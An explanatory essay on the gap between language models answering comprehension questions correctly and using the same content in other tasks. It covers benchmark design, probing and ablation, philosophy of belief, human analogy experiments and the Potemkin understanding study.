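# Does passing a comprehension test show that a language model can use what it has understood?

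## What does a comprehension test measure, and what counts as using the same content?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To find out whether a model has understood a text, researchers mostly use comprehension tests like those given in schools. They supply a passage, ask a question about it and mark the answer. This practice is older than the models. In 1999, Hirschman and colleagues collected 600 reading questions written for children in the third to sixth grades and tried a pattern-matching program on them.

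People want models to do more than answer questions about a passage. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) describes software that could compare a claimant's story with legal standards, or build a causal picture of a patient's condition from the notes. A comprehension score suggests that a model is ready for such work only if a model that can state something can also use it. A model may have a comprehension-use gap, meaning that it answers a question correctly but then ignores the same information in a task that depends on it.

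Dunietz and colleagues define the content of a passage as the information it "expresses, implies, or relies on". Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The north bridge is closed to lorries after 6 p.m." The sentence expresses a closure, implies that a lorry arriving at 7 p.m. cannot cross, and relies on the reader's knowledge that seven comes after six. To compare tasks, an evaluator needs a smaller piece of content that stays the same across them. Here that is the closure rule, which specifies the bridge, the vehicles and the hour the closure starts. A task other than the comprehension question then counts as using the content if a model can get it right only by relying on that rule.

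### The main kinds of comprehension test

In span extraction, the model answers by picking out a stretch of words from the passage, which is easier to mark than free prose. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known collection, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

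For the bridge passage, the question would be "When is it closed?" and the answer "after 6 p.m." A program can answer correctly by matching the word "when" to the only time in the sentence, without registering that the closure concerns lorries. Most SQuAD questions require a model to handle more rewording than this, but when Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 of them by hand, only 13.6% required combining several sentences. Dunietz and colleagues object that the format excludes inferred events altogether, because the answer has to appear in the text. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) describes a later version of SQuAD that adds questions the paragraph does not answer, so a model must also recognise when to give no answer.

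In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't have to formulate an answer, and the options give hints. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that automated systems beat random guessing with some or all of the passage missing, because they could use world knowledge instead. Stronger models can sometimes answer correctly without the question too. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed twelve models only the answer options. GPT-5 still picked the right one 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of this came from shallow cues, such as picking the odd one out. Often, though, the models guessed at the hidden question, which is a different skill from reading. When they did this and answered correctly on ARC, their guess matched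 the real question 83% of the time.

A model can also choose the right answer after faulty reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs with an error in the answer, the reasoning or both. For one Gemma model on true-or-false questions, about 96% of these outputs had wrong reasoning but a right answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "comprehension" for correct output that a model can reach by local association, without step-by-step search. Under that definition, a high multiple-choice score is evidence only of comprehension.

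Another family of tests gives the model a statement and asks whether it follows from the text. The answer is usually labelled entailment (definitely true given the text), contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (possibly true). From the bridge sentence, "No lorry may cross at 7 p.m." follows, while "No car may cross at 7 p.m." is neutral. This format does test inference, but the wording of the statements can reveal the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the statements alone, without the texts. It labelled 67% of one large dataset correctly and about 53% of another, while always choosing the most common label would have scored roughly 35%. The workers who wrote the statements had habits the classifier could use, such as putting "nobody" or "never" in contradictions.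 The classifier and the datasets are old, but any evaluator who commissions statements in bulk runs the same risk.

Paraphrase tests check whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS-X* (2019), a multilingual paraphrase dataset, repeats an example from its English predecessor, *PAWS* (2019), in which "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning. According to *PAWS*, models trained on an older set of question pairs tended to label any two sentences with many shared words as paraphrases. *PAWS* therefore provides 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, balanced between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. To pass, a model must attend to word order, but it doesn't have to infer anything from what it has read.

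When the content is a concept, the evaluator can ask for a definition. This works well with people because, as Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, human misunderstandings are few and systematic. Someone who believes that a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same error, so the definition exposes the misunderstanding. A model's errors need not be consistent in this way. A model can also reproduce a textbook definition without applying the concept to any particular poem.

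A simple way to check any such test is to remove part of the input. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on data with scrambled questions or scrambled passages. On SQuAD, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 79.1% to 4% without the real passage and to 14.8% without the real question, so SQuAD does require reading. On several of the artificial story tasks in bAbI, however, models scored over 80% with random questions.

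Even a test that passes this check usually doesn't measure whether the model can retrieve the content later, or whether it can recognize without prompting that a detail matters. The passage is still in front of the model when the question arrives, and the question names the topic. For example, a model asked "When is it closed?" can infer from the question that a closure matters.

### One fact, five uses

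Each task below depends on the same closure rule, and each takes away some of the help that the comprehension question gives.

1. Restate the rule in another language.
2. Infer: a lorry reaches the north bridge at 7 p.m. Can it cross?
3. Combine the rule with a second fact: lorries can reach the depot only by the north bridge. How late can a lorry set out across it for the depot?
4. Plan: several pages later, draw up an evening delivery round by lorry. The request does not mention the closure.
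5. Withhold: an operator has told the model not to disclose the bridge hours. A caller then asks about traffic in the town.

Restating the rule in another language requires almost no knowledge beyond the sentence itself, except of that language, so a poor translation may come from weak Portuguese rather than a failure to understand the rule. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages. They kept the question and the reference answer fixed and had the models always answer in English, so that skill in writing the other language could not affect the score. Answer quality still fell by about 17% relative to English passages.

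The inference about the 7 p.m. lorry could also be a comprehension question, as it would be in an entailment test. No natural line separates comprehension from use here, so the evaluator draws one by choosing which question counts as the comprehension test and then keeping the content the same for everything else.

Planning the delivery round is a different sort of task because nothing in the request points to the bridge, so the model has to apply the rule unprompted. The evaluator must also make sure that the rule affects which plan is correct. If the quickest route runs over the south bridge anyway, a model that has lost the closure will still produce a faultless plan. In the withholding task, a model that never took in the bridge hours will also keep them secret, so the result is informative only alongside a second run in which the caller asks and no instruction forbids the answer.

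The list runs from more help to less, but whether difficulty rises in the same order needs checking each time. Da Silva and Eicher graded their questions in six levels, from literal extraction up to evaluation. They expected no steady trend across the levels and found none. The largest losses between languages came in literal extraction and reorganisation, the supposedly shallow levels.

### The conditional failure rate

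To measure the gap, an evaluator pairs a comprehension question with a use task on the same content, repeats this over many items, and counts:

conditional failure rate = (items with comprehension passed and use failed) ÷ (items with comprehension passed)

Suppose there are 20 passages like the one about the bridge, and a model produces these results.

| | Use passed | Use failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
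| Comprehension passed | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Comprehension failed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The model answered the question correctly for 16 passages, then failed to use what it had just stated for 4 of them, a rate of 25%. The rate excludes the bottom row, which holds the passages where the model failed the question, including two where it passed the use task, perhaps by luck.

The overall scores are 80% for comprehension and 70% for use. The conditional failure rate can't be calculated from these two scores, and it is not the 10-point difference between them. The model failed the use task on six passages. It misread at most four of these, so it passed the comprehension test on at least two and possibly all six. The rate could therefore be anything from 2 ÷ 16 (12.5%) to 6 ÷ 16 (37.5%). Equal scores don't determine the rate either. A model with 16 out of 20 on both tasks might have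 a rate of zero, if it fails the same four passages on both, or of 25%, if it fails a different four on each.

All of this assumes that both tasks use the same 20 passages. A published reading score and a published planning score come from different items, so there are no pairs to count, and any difference between the scores could come from the task, the material, or both.

Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of this kind, the "potemkin rate", which is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. On yes-or-no questions they double this share, so that a rate of 1 corresponds to random guessing. A raw failure share of 20% therefore appears as 0.40, which can't be compared directly with an uncorrected rate like the 25% above.

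### Inside the model

A conditional failure rate measures how often content went unused, but not where that content was in the model at the time. To find that out, researchers look at the model's internal workings.

A model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers using the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer and word position are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from them. In the bridge example, a researcher would run the model on thousands of passages, some with the bridge closed to lorries and some with it open, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the information is decodable.

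Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation but leaves open whether the model uses the information. He cites an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a certain property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the availability of information and its causal use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that later layers may be unable to use what some probe can decode, but argues that success with a carefully chosen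 probe is good evidence that they could. That still leaves open whether they do use it on a given task.

Ablation addresses that question more directly. The researcher removes part of the activations while the model is running, for example by overwriting it with zeros or an average, and checks which abilities get worse. If removing the part that encodes the closure makes the model answer "When is it closed?" incorrectly but leaves the delivery plan unchanged, then the answer depended on that part and the plan did not. This inference is less reliable if the ablation is imprecise, because it can then damage much else.

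Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, define terms for these outcomes. A representation is deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context. Otherwise it is inert for that context, even if a probe can decode it. It is flexibly deployable if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. In the ablation example, the representation of the closure is therefore deployable for the question but inert for the plan. Lepori and colleagues found that the representations models form while reading artificial word sequences are often inert when a new task requires them.

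A model can also use content more visibly, by writing it out. Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If a model writes "the north bridge is shut to lorries by then" in its chain, it can use that sentence in the rest of the plan much as it would use the original rule. The chain is useful to an evaluator, but it is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks on the chains in their study, and in one of them GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its chain over 90% of the time. They still treated the chains only as soft evidence.

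### Three reasons for not using content

Suppose the model states the closing time correctly and then sends a lorry over the north bridge at 7 p.m. Planning a round with several stops and time limits is hard, and the model may be unable to do it however well it understood the passage about the bridge. The evaluator can test this by writing the closure into the planning request. If the plan is still wrong, the model did not fail because it had to get the closure from the passage.

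If the model plans a delivery round correctly when the request includes the rule but incorrectly when it doesn't, one explanation is that the model had the rule and the skill to apply it, but nothing in the request without the rule prompted it to do so.

The other explanation is that the model was disposed to do otherwise. Perhaps the user asked for the shortest route and the model's training favours doing what users literally ask, or an earlier instruction told it to disregard traffic notices. A reminder can correct this too, because it signals that the user cares about closures. Success after a reminder therefore rules out inability but doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is right. The chain of thought may help. If the model mentions the closure there and still routes the lorry across the bridge, it did consider the rule during the task, which points towards disposition or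 a planning mistake. If it never mentions the closure, that suggests that it didn't consider the rule, though a model can also leave out something that influenced its answer. A better test is to change what the model has reason to do, for instance by telling it, without naming any bridge, that legal routes take priority over short ones, and to see whether it still sends the lorry across.

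## Does understanding something include being able to use it?

Suppose a dispatcher reads that the north bridge is closed to lorries after 6 p.m. She can repeat the rule an hour later, but she sends a lorry over the bridge at 7 that evening. Some people would say she understood the rule and failed to apply it, while others would say she can't really have understood it. Philosophers disagree in much the same way, and their disagreement affects how to describe a model with a comprehension-use gap. Either the model understood the content and didn't use it, or it passed the comprehension test without understanding the content.

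### Knowing a rule and applying it

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them and can recite any of them, but still plays badly.

The intellectualist, as Ryle calls his opponent, believes that people act intelligently by first considering the right propositions. The intellectualist can reply that the poor player had only learned the maxims by heart and never "really" knew them, and that he would play well if he thought about them seriously during the game. Ryle answers that the player might still not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or might think of it without seeing that it fits the position or how to apply it. The dispatcher could likewise fail to think of the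 closure while planning, or think of it and still be unable to work out a legal route.

Giving the learner more facts does not solve the problem. Ryle describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see it, so the teacher adds another statement of the same kind, and so on without end. Ryle, who takes the puzzle from Lewis Carroll, concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to infer some facts from others, which a person shows by reasoning correctly rather than by reciting the rule.

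Ryle therefore counts being able to use a rule as part of knowing it, but he allows that someone can know any number of truths and still act foolishly. On his account, the dispatcher may know that the bridge is closed and lack only the skill of planning around closures.

Ryle's argument, though, works only against the idea that every intelligent act needs a separate, earlier act of considering a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, it does not count against an intellectualist who says instead that the good player is in a lasting state of grasping the maxims, which the poor player has not reached. Snowdon's later address, also titled *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there are two types of knowledge at all.

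### How many uses must a person have available?

If understanding a content includes some ability to use it, we need to say which uses. Gareth Evans proposed a fairly modest requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which philosophers call the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. If the dispatcher can think that the north bridge is closed and that the south bridge is open, she must also be able to think that the south bridge is closed. Otherwise she would be treating "the north bridge is closed" as a single signal, with no separate idea of the bridge or of being closed.

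The constraint applies to many thoughts but requires only one kind of ability, forming new combinations. It does not require the dispatcher to draw conclusions or plan a route, so she could satisfy it completely and still send the lorry over the bridge.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, sets a far wider requirement for beliefs. He defines subdoxastic states as psychological states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. For example, native speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, but they can't say how they know. Stich supposes for the sake of argument that they store the rules of their grammar somewhere in their minds. A speaker might also come to believe that if a certain rule holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she believes the rule, but she won't if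 her mind merely stores it for processing sentences, even though the same information is there.

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states, such as a speaker's stored grammar, have only a few specialised connections. He also thinks that people can normally become conscious of their beliefs but not of their stored grammar. If the dispatcher believes that the bridge is closed, she should be able to combine that belief with facts about depots, delivery times or an ambulance that needs the same road. A representation that only helped her answer "When is it closed?" would be closer to the stored grammar.

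Stich also allows for content with very limited uses. He accepts that a subdoxastic state represents a piece of information and denies only that it is a belief. He discusses an experiment by E. H. Hess in which men found a woman more attractive in a photograph with her pupils enlarged, but couldn't say how it differed from the original. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief, instead of bringing out one they already had. A comprehension question could do the same, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the reader had the content available before the question.

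Block (1995) borrows Stich's phrase and adds action to the list of uses. He defines a state as access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for rational control of action and for rational control of speech. He separates this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. He doesn't make speech a requirement, because he wants animals such as chimpanzees to count as having access-conscious states. He gives reportability the least weight of the three, although it is often the best practical guide to access-consciousness. Comprehension tests rely almost entirely on reports.

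Access consciousness depends only on what a representation does within a system. Researchers can therefore look for it without deciding whether the system experiences anything, and they have used the concept in experiments on the inner workings of language models.

Block's main example is blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision. An experimenter shows a vertical line in the damaged part of a patient's visual field, and the patient says he saw nothing. Asked to guess between vertical and horizontal, he answers "vertical". He would pass a two-option test, yet he can't volunteer the information or reason from it. Block defines access so that such guesses do not count, but he acknowledges that other definitions would include them, because access "comes in various degrees and kinds".

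### What one failure shows

On most of these accounts, the dispatcher's one mistake is too little to show that she never grasped the rule. Stich points out that people do not draw every inference their beliefs permit, and that some valid inferences may be psychologically impossible for them. Ryle describes people with know-how as tending to succeed, which allows for lapses. Only repeated failures, on different tasks that depend on the closure, would suggest that she doesn't believe it.

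Evans's constraint is stricter. In its strong form, it implies that if the dispatcher really cannot think that the south bridge is closed, she was not thinking that the north bridge is closed either. But a single wrong answer rarely proves that someone is incapable of a thought. *The Generality of Particular Thought* also raises objections to two arguments for the strong form and defends a weaker version.

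On Block's account, failure may mean only that the content was unavailable at that moment. He compares a thought to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be later, when his wife has it. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains that Block's original word, "poised", makes access a disposition, which people can have without showing it every time. *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block's revision of the 1995 article, dropped "poised" and required content to be "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct control of action. He wanted access to be something that actually happens, as experience does. Under the revised definition, whether the dispatcher had access to the closure depends on whether it was broadcast while she was planning. Even if it was, she could still have planned badly without making good use of it.

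Other philosophers treat belief as a matter of degree or circumstance. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* describes believing that there is beer in the fridge as having a cluster of dispositions, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. No one could list them all, just as no one could list everything a smart person is disposed to do. If belief is like a personality trait in this way, the dispatcher can have most of the dispositions that make up believing in the closure but lack some of them. Philosophers who think the mind is fragmented go further. They hold that a person has several separate bodies of belief that guide different behaviour, so the dispatcher's belief in the closure could guide her answers to questions but not her planning.

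*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues against giving what people say priority over what they do when deciding what they believe. Giving speech priority would mean treating the dispatcher's correct answer as what she believes and her plan as a slip. One defence of this priority appeals to Stich's criterion, on the grounds that the states behind what people say connect better with the rest of their thinking. The paper responds that these states meet the criterion only imperfectly, and that the states behind non-verbal behaviour meet it better than one might suppose. If so, the 7 p.m. lorry is as much evidence about what the dispatcher believes as her correct answer was.

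### Remembering a text without using it

Psychologists and teachers have long known that people can remember what they read and still get little use from it. Walter Kintsch, a psychologist who studied reading, distinguished a reader's memory for a text from a model of the situation the text describes. Memory for the text contains its statements and how they connect. A reader builds a situation model by also drawing on what she already knows. A dispatcher who remembers only the text of a closure notice can repeat the closing time. If she has also combined the notice with her knowledge of the town, she can see that the closure cuts off the depot, even though the notice doesn't mention it. Kintsch thought that a reader can remember a text without much of a situation model, but needs one to use the text in new circumstances.

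This would mean that many failures to use a text are deeper failures to comprehend it, which questions about its wording can't detect. But people can also fail to use something they have understood well. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained in *The Aims of Education* that schools fill pupils with "inert ideas", which pupils take in but never apply or combine with other ideas. Psychologists now call knowledge inert when someone could apply it if told to but doesn't think of it when it would help solve a problem. To distinguish inert knowledge from shallow reading, an experimenter has to give two groups the same material and tell only one of them that it is relevant to the problem.

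### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, ran experiments of this kind with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Few people think of this unaided. In one experiment, 4 of 50 students who had read nothing beforehand did.

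Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on each will explode if a large force passes. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. When students had the story in front of them and knew it might help, 76% found the matching solution to the tumour problem. Some of these answers were incomplete, for instance leaving out that the rays must be weak.

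The fourth experiment tested whether people would use the story without being told to. Twenty-seven students took part in what looked like a memory study. They memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, and wrote down each one from memory. After a short break they received the tumour problem. For 12 of the students, the instructions added that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint. The other 15 got the same problem without that sentence.

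| | Solved the problem | Average recall of the fortress story (out of 43 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 11 of 12 (92%) | 32.1 |
| Without the hint | 3 of 15 (20%) | 33.5 |

The groups remembered the story equally well, so memory can't explain the difference. If every participant is counted as having passed a comprehension test, the conditional failure rate was 80% without the hint and 8% with it. The 20% success rate without the hint probably overstates how many students used the stories. Two of the three students who succeeded without it gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Gick and Holyoak think it likely that only one of the 15 noticed the connection and applied it successfully.

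The fifth experiment dropped the distracting stories and gave the hint to students who had first tried without it. Of the 37 students who read the fortress story, 16 (43%) solved the problem before any hint, including two who solved it before reading the story. The experimenters then asked the remaining 21 to try to use the story, and 12 succeeded. Extra time alone doesn't explain this, because none of the ten students who read an unrelated story found the solution after reading it. In one version, students read and memorised the fortress story after they had started on the tumour problem, but they were no more likely to notice the connection than those who read the story first.

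A hint may help by directing attention to a story that the student already understands well enough. Gick and Holyoak suggest another explanation, based on a theory by Kintsch and Teun van Dijk in which readers summarise a text at several levels of generality. A memory task encourages people to concentrate on details such as roads and mines, and the hint may lead them to work out a more general summary, such as "divide the force and bring it together at the target". If so, they did not understand the story in a form suited to the problem until after the hint. The solution rates are compatible with both explanations.

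Nine of the 21 students in the fifth experiment still failed after a hint. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the tumour problem, with instructions to use the first problem if they could. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, only 9 went on to divide the rays. Some of their plans differed from the general's, for example by having the soldiers regroup near the fortress, which rays can't do. Most students had also proposed several solutions, so the useful one was easy to overlook.

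Later researchers have treated the need for a hint as a general finding. In Pedone's (2001) summary of the work, about 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it once they are given a hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing results with and without a hint as a way to study retrieval separately from mapping one problem onto another once a person has both in mind.

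How often people fail to make the connection depends heavily on the material. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example to solve another problem, but that unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look different. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people would transfer a solution more easily once they had drawn a general pattern from examples. There is also some evidence that people do notice connections. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem spontaneously picked up on relevant clues given afterwards, without being told that the clues were relevant.

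The 80% failure rate should therefore not serve as a human baseline for tasks like the delivery round. It comes from 15 students working on a single puzzle, which required them to see that an army resembles a beam of rays. The dispatcher only has to remember a bridge while planning a route over it, which people presumably manage far more often.

The experiments do show that knowing the story made people more likely to solve the problem, that many who knew it did not use it, and that a vague hint was often enough to change this. If a pupil scores well on comprehension but then fails to solve a related problem, the teacher has reason to try a reminder before concluding that the pupil didn't understand. A reminder is also worth trying with a model, but the human success rates don't apply to models, because a model's misunderstandings need not resemble a person's.

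## Does a model that can define a concept also apply it?

A model that defines a concept correctly has stated the content in its own words, so later mistakes with that concept are good evidence of a gap between comprehension and use. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but chose words that did not rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it seemed to recognise that they did not rhyme. The researchers describe this combination as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

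### Keystones

Mancoridis and colleagues define when an exam written for people is also a fair test of a model. They start from the set of all strings of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, including mistaken ones, and F_l contains every interpretation a language model might have.

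A keystone is a minimal set of strings, S, that only people who interpret the concept correctly get entirely right. Formally, let F_h be the set of possible human interpretations and f* the correct one. If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. An exam works for people if it contains a keystone, because nobody who misunderstands the concept can answer every question correctly.

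The table below applies this to haikus, which have three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people only ever have one of the first three interpretations.

| Interpretation | The definition "5-7-5" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A person who accepts any three-line poem | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A language model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

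The definition is then a keystone by itself, because only people who interpret the concept correctly accept it. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone, because someone who thinks any three-line poem is a haiku would also classify it correctly. The model accepts the definition but wrongly accepts the 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. That poem is therefore a potemkin, and the model has potemkin understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, because every interpretation a model could have would then be one a person could have, and only f* among those passes. This condition is stricter than necessary. The test would still work if models had only some of the misunderstandings that people have, and it fails only if models have misunderstandings that people never have.

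A potemkin shows that models have such misunderstandings only if the definition is a keystone for people. If even one student memorises the definition and still accepts 5-8-5 poems, she has the same interpretation as the model, and the definition is not a keystone.

### The results for 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define each one. The researchers marked the definitions, and 211 of the 224 (94.2%) were correct.

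Three further tasks tested whether the model could use the concept. In classification, it decided whether something was an example of the concept, for instance whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, it wrote an example that also met other conditions, such as involving friendship and including the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

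Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, to account for chance, so the models got about 27.5% of classification questions wrong, compared with 40% on each of the other two tasks. The models therefore made the fewest errors on classification, even though it has the highest potemkin rate.

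*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling inflates the numbers. The post halves all three rates to undo this, which makes errors in generation and editing look half as common as they were. For example, Gemini 2.0's generation rate in game theory was 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which is only possible if the model got every task wrong.

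The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. The table below averages the seven models' rates of wrong answers, with the doubling removed.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of the game theory tasks required more than an understanding of the concept. In one, the model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. In some versions, no number could appear twice. A student could understand Pareto optimality well and still make mistakes on this task. Of the 791 edits, 630 were in game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects how well models alter payoff tables.

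The classification questions on psychological biases have a different weakness. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three experts. A model that disagreed may have understood the bias but read the post differently. The experts also had the definition on screen while they judged, whereas the models were given the concept's name without a definition.

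### The missing human comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give these tasks to people. They write that "we have faith" that someone who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. To show that the tasks weren't too hard for people, they give examples of models' mistakes, chosen because people typically wouldn't make them. The LessWrong post replies that students do memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding much. Ryle's chess player, who could recite every maxim and still played badly, is a similar case. The post's author suspects that people would fail less often than models, but this is also a guess.

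The study has no human results, so it cannot show whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. Regardless of how people would have done, a 40% error rate in generation and editing matters to anyone who wants to rely on such a model.

It is less clear what requiring a correct definition adds. The models got only 13 definitions wrong, so excluding those cases leaves the potemkin rate close to the plain error rate on the three tasks. Thirteen cases are also too few to show whether models apply a concept better when they can define it.

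### Is one definition enough?

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a single definition is a weak keystone. We might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that she understands it. They therefore simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. Longer keystones improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with a 95% chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 60% of the time if its errors were independent.

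We can also test whether a model knows a definition by asking it either to write one or to judge whether a given one is valid. Judging is closer to the formal framework, in which an interpretation judges strings. The benchmark asked models to write definitions, and they may be much worse at judging them. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard and an equal number of falsified versions, made by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. In one, the definition of a hyperparameter no longer mentioned the neural network whose structure it sets.

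Most of the models, including GPT-5.2, usually caught the falsified definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it. Ejaz and colleagues did not ask the models to apply the terms, but their results suggest that a model's verdict on a definition depends partly on how readily it finds fault in general. Replacing written definitions with true-or-false questions would therefore not necessarily make a better keystone.

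### Models that reject their own examples

A model that fails to apply a concept might have a mistaken but consistent idea of it, like a person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it might have no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts. Each model then judged, in a separate query, whether each of its examples was an instance of the concept.

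The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which gives an incoherence score of 0.22 because the score is twice the contradiction rate. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5, but only 1.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. On game theory, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself slightly more than half the time, which is no better than chance.

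This test doesn't require a comparison with humans, because if a model writes a slant rhyme on request and later classifies it as not a slant rhyme, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The results are also hard to reconcile with the formal framework, because a single function f can't describe a model that classifies the same string differently depending on the task.

But a model can contradict itself without having two conflicting ideas of the concept. A poet who writes a bad rhyme and notices it on rereading would count as incoherent on this test. GPT-4o may have done the same when it recognised that its ABAB lines didn't rhyme. Models also had to write false examples, and one that accidentally wrote a true example and then labelled it correctly would count as contradicting itself.

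Mancoridis and colleagues extended self-marking to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, they asked it to write five related questions and answer them. The model then made a second version of each answer with a subtle error in it, and graded both versions. The researchers counted any grade that differed from the expected one as a potemkin.

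In their example, Claude correctly answers a question about second cousins. It then writes a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answers "third cousins", but disagrees with that answer when grading it.

The models gave an unexpected grade about 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to get a potemkin rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound because the test does not catch a model that accepts its own wrong answer. They reason that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading. However, the models had instructions to reject an answer if any of its reasoning was wrong, so an arithmetic slip could be enough to cause a disagreement. A model asked to introduce an error might also fail to do so, and then correctly accept an answer that it was supposed to reject. The 31% is therefore a lower bound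 on mistakes of some kind, and an unknown share of them are about the concept.

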